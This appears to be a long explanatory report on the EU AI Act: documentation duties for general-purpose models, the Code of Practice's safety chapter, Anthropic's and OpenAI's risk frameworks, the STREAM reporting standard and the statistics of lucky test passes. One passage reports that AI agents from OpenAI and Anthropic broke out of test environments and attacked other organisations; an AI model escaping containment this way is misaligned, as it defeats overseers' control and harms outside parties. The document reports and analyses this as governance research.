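The Luxembourg overview also lists more specialised work under way: prEN 18281, on evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems, and an international project on language systems. prEN 18281 could help the maker of a melanoma detector choose and measure its metrics, but it can't determine how many missed cancers a hospital should accept.

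### Should providers mark their own work?

The provider of an Annex III system usually decides for itself whether the system's test results are good enough, and it has a financial interest in that decision. People harmed by the system's mistakes, such as rejected applicants, have no say. A provider may set its threshold too low, and a procedural standard wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

The usual reply is that no single number fits every use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" because high-risk systems vary so much and setting a threshold involves value judgements. The melanoma example supports this conclusion, since a legal minimum suited to a tool that supplements visits to a family doctor would be too low for one that replaces a specialist.

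The reply refutes the case for putting a single threshold in the Act, but it doesn't show that the provider should make the final decision. Standards bodies could set minimums for narrow, well-studied uses, as the Commission's request allows. For other uses, an outside reviewer could accept that thresholds must vary and still reject a provider's reasons for choosing a particular one. Market surveillance authorities can do this, though usually only after the product is on sale. The researchers warn that outsiders may lack the access and resources to assess these choices.

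Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance, which could make such a challenge harder. If Part 4 prescribes only a procedure for choosing a threshold, but its Annex Z lists the whole accuracy requirement in Article 15(1) as covered, a provider could follow every step and still choose a weak threshold. The authority would then have to prove that the result is inappropriate. The standards bodies could prevent this by narrowing the coverage listed in Annex Z or by requiring evidence that the threshold is adequate.

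It therefore matters who writes the standards and who can watch them being written. The Commission requires CEN and CENELEC to report on how they ensured effective participation by smaller firms and civil society. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness in this process. Price is also an obstacle for applicants and patients who want to see what is being decided, because the German edition of the draft risk management standard costs at least €173.40.

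## What must providers of general-purpose models document?

Only the maker of a general-purpose model knows how it trained the model, so Article 53 of the AI Act requires it to keep two records, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The first covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and the maker gives it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, such as recruitment tools. These companies can choose their own pass marks. Annexes XI and XII list the minimum contents of each record. The maker must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

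The technical documentation of a high-risk system must show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. Article 53 sets no level of performance for a general-purpose model, so the provider only has to describe the model, and the documentation could comply with the law even if the model got half its answers wrong.

### The record for authorities

Section 1 of Annex XI applies to all general-purpose models except some open-source ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, the provider starts with a general description of the model. This covers its intended tasks, the kinds of AI system it can go into, its acceptable use policy, release date, licence, input and output types, architecture, and number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

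The provider then describes how it developed the model, including the training methods, the main design choices and assumptions, and what the model optimises for. It records the source and amount of the training, testing and validation data, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how it looked for biases. It also reports the computing power and time used for training, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The level of detail depends on the model's size and risk profile.

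Energy figures from different companies may not be comparable. The Commission can adopt rules on how to measure computing power and energy, but LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note gave energy reporting a low priority.

Section 1 requires information about the test data but has no item for test results. Providers must still include the results, because Article 53 itself requires "the results of its evaluation" and the annex is only a minimum. But neither text specifies which tests to run or how to report them, so a provider that ran twenty tests might include only the five on which the model did best. That would be hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 53, but the AI Office would have to learn of the other fifteen tests before it could object.

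Section 2 is more specific but applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must describe their evaluation strategies in detail and include the results. The strategies must include "evaluation criteria, metrics and the methodology on the identification of limitations". Where applicable, providers must also describe adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), later adaptations such as fine-tuning, and how the software components fit together.

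Section 2 requires criteria for judging results, so reporting only scores is not enough. For example, if a model completes 12 of 40 tasks in a test of whether it can help someone break into a computer network, the record should also state what number would have caused concern. However, Section 2 doesn't contain the word "prior", which Article 9(8) uses for high-risk systems, so a provider could decide after the test that 15 tasks was the limit and still have a criterion to report. Article 55 and the Code of Practice's safety chapter add separate duties on risk for these models.

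### What companies that build on the model receive

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page shows a shorter list, aimed at engineers who have to make the model work inside a product.

| Information | Authorities (Annex XI) | Companies building on the model (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, use policy, release date, licence | yes | yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | yes | yes |
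| Type, source and cleaning of the data | yes | yes |
| Number of data points, checks for bias | yes | not listed |
| Reasons for the main design choices | yes | not listed |
| Computing power, training time, energy | yes | not listed |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | not listed | yes |
| Relevant software versions | not listed | yes |
| Evaluation results and criteria | listed for models with systemic risk | not listed |

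A company may be entitled to more than the items in the right-hand column. Article 53 also requires the information to give the company "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to enable it to comply with its own duties under the Act. The company could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without seeing some test results. The maker could reply that the results are a trade secret, since Article 53 protects confidential business information. A summary of the model's known weaknesses would often satisfy both sides.

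### Which models need these records

The range of tasks a model can do is hard to measure, so the European Commission's guidelines use computing power as an indicator. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the computing power is:

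training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 7 billion parameters passes 10²³ operations after about 2.4 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). The 10²³ figure is only a guide, because the Act still requires generality. A model that can only transcribe speech would not qualify as general-purpose, however much computing power its training took.

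The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes exceeding this threshold as a sign that a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but it will base its enforcement on them.

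Providers of open-source models don't have to keep either record if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish its parameters and information on its architecture and how to use it. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that builds on an exempt model can examine it directly, but has no right under Article 53 to an account of how the provider selected the training data.

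Someone who modifies a model can become its provider. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission assumes this when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

Few recruitment companies will come near these limits. Suppose a company takes a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 7 trillion tokens, and trains it further on 100,000 CVs of about 1,000 tokens each. By the rule of thumb, the original training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and the extra training about 4.2 × 10¹⁹. The company would need more than 20,000 times as much extra training to reach a third of the original.

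But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. Training on 100,000 CVs could noticeably alter how the model ranks applicants. If the system is high-risk, the company must describe the extra training in its own Annex IV file. For other uses, it may not have to document the training at all.

### The Model Documentation Form

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with comments from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. In their introduction in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Oliver and Bommasani (2025) describe the transparency chapter as three measures, which cover both records in Article 53. The first measure comes with a form that combines the contents of Annexes XI and XII.

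The form begins with the identity of the provider and the model. Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*, a copy of the template, includes a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a digital fingerprint of its files. This helps a company check that the model it tested is the one documented. Later fields cover the model's properties, distribution and licence, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy consumption. The form has no field for evaluation results, so a provider has to record them elsewhere to satisfy Article 53.

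The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each field as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Providers should give those companies their part without waiting for a request. Authorities get theirs only after the AI Office asks for it and states the legal basis and purpose of the request. A national authority investigating a recruitment tool therefore has to go through the AI Office to see the form for the underlying model.

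Signatories update the form when the model changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market, though Article 53 sets no retention period. Providers of high-risk systems also keep their technical documentation for ten years, so an authority investigating an old hiring decision could in principle consult both records.

### Why signing the Code is not the same as following a standard

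Under Article 53, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard for these duties exists. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code does not bring a presumption of compliance. The version the European Commission presents states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

A provider that fills in the Code's form can cite it as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office may still decide that the answers fall short of Article 53, for example because the account of training data is too vague. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard on documenting data, the Office would have to rebut a presumption of conformity to reach that decision.

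Signing still has practical advantages. A provider that neither signs nor follows a standard must show the European Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. The *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists reports from non-signatories among the documents the Commission expects providers to submit. The ordinary Annex XI record is not on that list, so the provider usually keeps it until the AI Office requests it.

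Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. A company choosing a language model should check whether its maker has signed, because a maker that hasn't may have no standard set of information to provide.

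### A recruitment tool built on another company's model

Suppose a small company pays for online access to a language model and uses it to read CVs and score applicants, without training the model further. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the maker keeps the duties for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. If it has, a company that brings the model into the EU anyway takes on the model duties too.

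The recruitment company receives the items in Annex XII, some of which affect whether it can build the product. If the acceptable use policy forbids automated hiring decisions, the company needs a different model or the maker's permission. If the model's input limit is 8,000 tokens, ten CVs of 1,000 tokens each won't fit in one request, and software that cuts off the excess would leave out the last applicants.

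The information that Annex XII requires from the model's maker doesn't include how often the company's tool finds qualified applicants. The maker couldn't supply this detection rate, because it depends on the company's instructions to the model, the decision threshold and the applicants. A maker might report that its model answers 90% of university exam questions correctly, but that isn't evidence of how well the model sorts CVs. The recruitment company has to set its own thresholds and measure the detection rate, overall and for each relevant group.

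It can also test for bias without the maker's help. For example, the company could run each of 500 CVs through the tool twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Suppose the tool puts forward 210 CVs with a man's name and 195 with a woman's. The result differs for 35 CVs, of which 25 succeed only with the man's name and 10 only with the woman's. If names had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This is good evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the training data or the company's own instructions.

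Some questions need the maker's cooperation. If the company tests the tool on CVs from a public website, the model may have been trained on them, and the results could look better than they should. Only the maker can check this, but the company can reduce the risk by testing on recent, unpublished applications. It also needs to know when the maker will replace the model, since its test results may not hold for a new version.

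Article 25 requires a written agreement between the recruitment company and its suppliers, which is meant to fill such gaps. Makers of free, open-source components don't need such an agreement, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. A useful agreement would name the model version and require the supplier to give notice before any change and share evaluation results relevant to recruitment.

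A small company may not be able to negotiate those terms with a much larger one, and Article 25 has no rule for what happens if the two can't agree. It also doesn't apply until December 2027. Article 53 already applies, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a company that uses one of these older models might receive the provider's information only four months before its own deadline.

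If the maker still refuses, the company should ask in writing for the Annex XII items and explain which of its own legal duties the missing information affects. Signatories of the Code have promised to answer requests for necessary additional information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The company can then report the maker to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a dedicated channel for companies in this position.

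A complaint may lead to a penalty for the maker, but it won't give the recruitment company the information missing from its file. The AI Office has to keep trade secrets confidential, so it can't simply pass on the Annex XI record. The recruitment company must still demonstrate that its system complies, even if the maker refuses to provide the information. If the company's own tests can't make up for what is missing, it has to change models or keep the tool off the market. The difficulty that Punzi and colleagues predicted for recruitment tools is therefore commercial as well as legal, and it is a good reason to ask for the documents before choosing a model.

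### What the AI Office has enforced so far

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page explains that the Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if these are not enough.

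The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers that the Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready.

The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed these requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that hadn't published a training summary. A company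 that doesn't answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments that summer and attacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests about the incidents and was assessing the replies. By 6 December the Commission had announced no fine or recall under these powers.

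Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The same doubt applies to documentation, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that keeps a model for internal research could argue that it doesn't need an Annex XI record yet.

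Even a complete record depends on the provider's honesty. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The AI Office already has the legal power to test models itself, but it had not publicly done so by early December 2026.

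## Must the most capable models be judged against risk limits set in advance?

Article 55 of the AI Act adds four duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, with "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Unlike Article 9(8), which requires "prior defined" thresholds, Article 55 doesn't mention thresholds, so it doesn't settle whether a provider must choose them before testing.

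The Act itself doesn't require providers of the most capable models to fix their risk limits in advance. The word "protocols" doesn't create that duty. Although people write a protocol before a test, it can specify the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring without specifying what score would make a model too dangerous to release.

The voluntary Code of Practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to write down their risk limits, though they may revise them, even after a test. Nine independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they describe the chapter as one way to meet the systemic-risk duties.

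### What the company writes down

A signatory first writes a safety framework, a document that explains how it will assess systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. Every framework has to cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour; and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, the signatory defines risk tiers, levels of danger based on what a model can do.

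A tier works differently from the pass mark for a recruitment tool. A high score on a test of hacking ability indicates greater risk, so the company needs the stronger safeguards its framework lists for that tier, such as filters on what users can ask. The score doesn't automatically keep the model off the market. The company must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, which gives it time to prepare the next set of safeguards.

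The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. If a new model reaches the top tier, the company must add a higher one. The chapter therefore makes it unavoidable that companies will set some limits after they know how their latest model performed.

A tier can be measurable without being a number. A company could define one as the ability to give a beginner substantial help in breaking into a computer network, and then test the model on 40 break-in tasks. It would have to decide how many completed tasks amount to substantial help. The chapter requires the framework to include the tier, but doesn't expressly require it to include that number. A company could therefore change how it interprets the score without changing the tier.

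The chapter has firmer requirements for when to test. The framework must specify and justify trigger points, such as a certain amount of training computation, at which the company runs lighter tests during development.

### From the test result to the decision

Before release, the company carries out a full assessment. It identifies the risks, evaluates the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and compares the result with its criteria. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well, but the company alone decides whether the risk is acceptable.

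The company must add a safety margin when it applies its criteria, to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, safeguards that people get around, and tests that did not reveal everything the model can do. The chapter does not specify how large the margin must be.

Suppose a company decides that completing 15 of the 40 break-in tasks would put a model in the next tier, and its model completes 12. With a margin of two tasks, the model stays below that tier, but with a margin of four, the company has to treat the model as if it had reached the tier. Chance alone would justify a wide margin, because the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 40 runs from about 6 tasks to about 18. If the company sets the margin after seeing the result, it is also choosing the model's tier.

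If the risk is acceptable, the company may continue developing the model or release it. If it isn't, the company must take appropriate measures before doing either, such as holding back or restricting the model and adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

The company records this in a Model Report for the AI Office. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, give the safety margins, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, explain how it ran and scored each test, and provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. An official can read these samples to see, for example, whether a failed break-in attempt came close to succeeding.

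### What the company may change after a test

The chapter requires signatories to update their frameworks "as appropriate" and doesn't bar them from doing so between a test and a release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore goes too far when it says the advance criteria ensure that companies can't flexibly adjust their tolerance for risk ahead of a release decision.

It does set two deadlines for approving the framework: four weeks after the company notifies the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk criterion, and two weeks before the model goes on the market. Neither deadline depends on the date of a test.

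Suppose a company finishes testing a model on 6 November and plans to release it on 30 November. The model has reached a tier whose safeguards aren't ready. No provision expressly stops the company from redefining that tier on 9 November. The company would have to send the new framework to the AI Office by 16 November, with a dated changelog explaining how and why it changed, and justify how the new criteria keep the risk acceptable. Moving a tier only to avoid its safeguards would be hard to defend, because signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk.

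| Item | When the company must have it | Later changes | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers, other criteria and the safeguards for each tier | When it approves the framework | Allowed, with a dated explanation | The full framework, within five business days of approval |
| Score that counts as reaching a tier | No express deadline | No express rule | Evaluation results and scoring methods, in the Model Report |
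| Safety margin | When it judges the risk | No express rule | Details in the Model Report |
| Reasons for release | Before release | Required if events seriously undermine them | The Model Report, normally by the day of release |

The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, as long as an interim version contains the reasons for release. Either way, the Office will have the old tiers, the new tiers and the results. The chapter doesn't expressly require the report to include test dates, so the Office may have to ask for them. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions and show them on request.

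The chapter uses a test score as a limit only in an exemption. A company can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible difference. The company can't change that limit after the test, but it can still argue about which benchmarks are relevant.

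### How Anthropic and OpenAI state their limits

Anthropic and OpenAI, both signatories, publish their own safety frameworks, but these aren't necessarily the documents they give the AI Office. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, leaves legal requirements that go beyond it to separate documents.

Most of Anthropic's limits describe a capability. One covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Another covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. The policy doesn't attach a test score to either. Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy requires a reasoned analysis in a published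 Risk Report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether that analysis is adequate.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has two capability levels, which OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. For AI that improves AI, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, describes the High level as a model that would help about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer. OpenAI also has "indicative thresholds", test results which suggest that a model may have reached a level, but it hadn't published them in its 2025 model reports.

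| Company and risk | Limit as written | Public test score? | How the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | Described capability | No | Reasoned analysis in a Risk Report |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Described capability, or a doubled rate of progress | No | Observation or expectation |
| OpenAI, High and Critical levels | Described capability | No | Tests, indicative thresholds and expert assessment |

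A limit that describes a capability is closer to what people fear than a test score is, and it doesn't go out of date when models master a benchmark. But an outsider can't check whether a model has reached that limit without knowing how the company uses test scores to decide. These frameworks therefore specify in advance which harm to avoid but leave much of the measurement undecided.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company had concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI was cautious in treating this doubt as a reason to act. But if it had decided that Critical capabilities were "unlikely", outsiders would have had no published score to check that decision against.

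### Limits that companies have revised

Anthropic's experience shows how difficult it is to keep to detailed plans. In its version log, Anthropic (2026) reviews the first year of its policy and lists several lapses. It had replaced its policy's tasks for testing a model's ability to work on its own because it thought the new ones were better. In one area, it didn't design its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy required, because its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. It also finished one round of evaluations three days late, and later extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

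Anthropic changed its policy twice in the spring of 2025. In March it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split its threshold for AI research into two. On 14 May it narrowed a security standard. The standard had already excluded protection against insiders working for highly sophisticated states, and the amendment extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic published its report on Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. Anthropic called the amendment minor. It did not change the danger threshold, but it reduced what the company had to do once a model reached it, which can matter just as much.

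Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards in time. Version 3.0 replaced this with plans for the company and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own. Anthropic released four more versions by July, one of which revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

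OpenAI's 2025 revision removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, and the company now handles it in other ways, such as restrictions on political campaigning. As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI must still set tiers for harmful manipulation in the framework it gives the AI Office, so the Code is stricter here than the public framework. The title of a news report, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025), describes another change: OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases high-risk AI.

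### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's limit for automated AI research looks the most like a measurement. A model crosses the limit if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also considers the limit crossed if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" progress in AI capabilities at double the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

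Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Because gains multiply, two years of such progress is:

9 × 9 = 81

The threshold in this example is therefore an 81-fold gain in a year, not an 18-fold one. A threshold based on researchers' productivity would probably be lower, since doubling their output doesn't necessarily double progress. Version 3.0 could be read as using either measure, and Anthropic settled on the rate of progress in April 2026.

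In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The company had added the words "or expect" to its policy months earlier, so it was applying an existing rule. The decision also went against its short-term interest, because crossing the threshold calls for tighter security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review. Waiting for a measured doubling could leave too little time to put these measures in place.

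But a forecast is harder to check than a test. Outsiders would need to know which future models Anthropic had in mind and how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. Nobody can observe that rate directly, and the policy doesn't specify an index for measuring overall capability, so two careful teams could apply the same threshold and reach opposite conclusions.

The practical effect is also unclear. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and is heavily redacted. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. If only future models would cross it, the company could argue that its current models don't trigger this requirement, although its plan for the threshold includes outside review anyway.

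### Why companies want room to revise, and what critics say

Anthropic says competition is the main reason for its 2026 rewrite. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The Risk Reports are meant to help with this. They must state when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rival models.

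The Code reflects a limited version of this reasoning. Under the chapter, a signatory doesn't have to protect a model against theft if a more capable model is already free to download. But the chapter has no general exception for competition in release decisions. The company must determine that the risks from its own model are acceptable.

The companies' other reason is that the science of testing is young. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold it then used for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a separate report on the risk of sabotage because it didn't want to rely on that judgement alone.

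Critics reply that a company can use this freedom to drop whatever is inconvenient. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejects OpenAI's argument that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm. The first version of the framework had a Critical level for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their interests. The blogger argues that the developer isn't excused from addressing that risk just because society may need to respond to it too. ailabwatch points out that the second version didn't explain OpenAI's capability tests in detail and hadn't yet specified how the company would respond to Critical capabilities.

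The argument from competition is about whether a company should act on a limit when its rivals won't, so it isn't a reason to keep the limit vague. The argument from immature science is stronger, since a company that has found a better test should use it. But that is a reason to revise a limit openly, which a company can do only if it has already stated one.

Loose company policies could also weaken the Code. The chapter requires frameworks to be "state of the art", which means going beyond best practice, and it defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best. If the leading companies all loosen their methods, a loose framework will look better by comparison.

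### STREAM: what result would have changed the conclusion?

Under a reporting standard called STREAM, companies instead remain free to use judgement but disclose how they could have reached a different conclusion. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the standard, set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with advice from 23 experts in government, industry, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It grades the report, not the model, so a company could score well with a dangerous model or a poor test as long as readers can see the problem.

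Two criteria concern limits. Under the first, the report should state which scores on each test would suggest that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the company chose those ranges before or after running the test. Under the second, the report earns partial credit for stating what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion, and full credit if it also states whether the company preregistered this interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party.

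Read literally, the criterion rewards disclosure, so a company that admits it preregistered nothing can still get full credit. That is a modest demand, but it would prevent readers from mistaking a limit chosen afterwards for one chosen beforehand. McCaslin and colleagues argue for preregistration itself as a protection against "goal-post shifting" by companies with an interest in the result.

Their model answer shows what a good statement looks like. A fictional developer told the British and American government AI institutes beforehand that it would raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions held:

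- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- It causes a major increase in danger in four or more threat scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel want stricter safeguards.

Suppose a model meets the first and third conditions, but improves novices' performance by only 28 points, raises the danger in three scenarios and splits the panel evenly. It meets two conditions out of five, so its rating stays the same. A developer that wrote the rule after seeing these results could justify either rating by requiring two conditions or three. The last condition also shows that a company can commit in advance to expert judgement, by deciding how much the panel's vote will count before it knows the result.

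The Code's Model Report comes close to this. It must list foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold, but these may all be future developments, such as a new way around the safeguards. The chapter doesn't expressly require the company to state which test results would have changed its decision, or whether it told anyone this beforehand.

### How company reports scored

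*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in its summary, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included the criterion on what would have changed the conclusion.

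Anthropic came closest in one respect, because it published a threshold for each benchmark. But its report didn't clearly explain how the benchmark results would have combined to produce a different risk level. OpenAI had internal indicative thresholds but didn't publish them.

A limit is also incomplete unless it specifies the exact form of the test, including the grading, because a company that fixes only the number can still influence the outcome by choosing the format. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later used a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models would have exceeded a limit of 40% on the easier version, but only o3 would have exceeded it on the harder one.

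Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. A common reason for ruling out a risk is that the model performs worse than experts, and readers of the original report couldn't tell that this reason didn't apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is inexact because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

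Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of applying rigid limits. They recommend that companies preregister an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected. A company could depart from this set, but would have to explain why. This answers much of the argument that the science is too immature for limits set in advance, because it requires a company to disclose its current thinking without binding it to a test that may turn out to be poor.

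The grades need some caution because all three graders helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that others could score the same reports differently. They did send their assessments to the companies for comment. They also chose some of the most detailed reports, so other developers' reports may well have scored worse. All three reports appeared before STREAM and the Code's final text. No later scoring of company reports against STREAM appears to have been published by early December 2026, so there is no comparable evidence on whether the Code has improved such reports.

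## Do thresholds fixed in advance make test results more trustworthy?

Fixing a threshold in advance makes a test result more trustworthy because it limits how often a system can pass by luck, though the threshold may still be a poor one. The limit on lucky passes follows from arithmetic, but the evidence that registering plans has changed results in practice is mixed.

### How a weak system passes

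Suppose a melanoma detector truly finds 88% of melanomas and its provider requires 90%. The provider tests it on 200 cases, so the detector must find at least 180. It will find 176 on average, but some samples happen to contain easier cases than others. If the cases are independent, the chance that it finds exactly *k* of them is:

P(*k*) = C(200, *k*) × 0.88ᵏ × 0.12²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* cases out of 200. Adding up P(*k*) for every *k* from 180 to 200 gives 0.227. The detector isn't good enough, yet it passes about 23% of the time, even if the provider is honest.

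Now suppose the provider repeats the test on 200 new cases each time the detector fails, and reports only the pass. The chance of failing a single test is 0.773, so the chance of failing five in a row is 0.773⁵, or about 0.28. The provider therefore has a 72% chance of at least one pass in five attempts.

| Attempts | 200 cases, at least 90% found | 1,000 cases, at least 90% found | 200 cases, whole 95% interval above 90% |
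|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 3% | under 1% |
| 5 | 72% | 13% | 4% |
| 10 | 92% | 24% | 7% |

A larger test, or a rule that allows for chance, makes a lucky pass much rarer. Under the rule in the last column, the detector has to find 187 of the 200. But undisclosed repeat tests still multiply the risk of a lucky pass.

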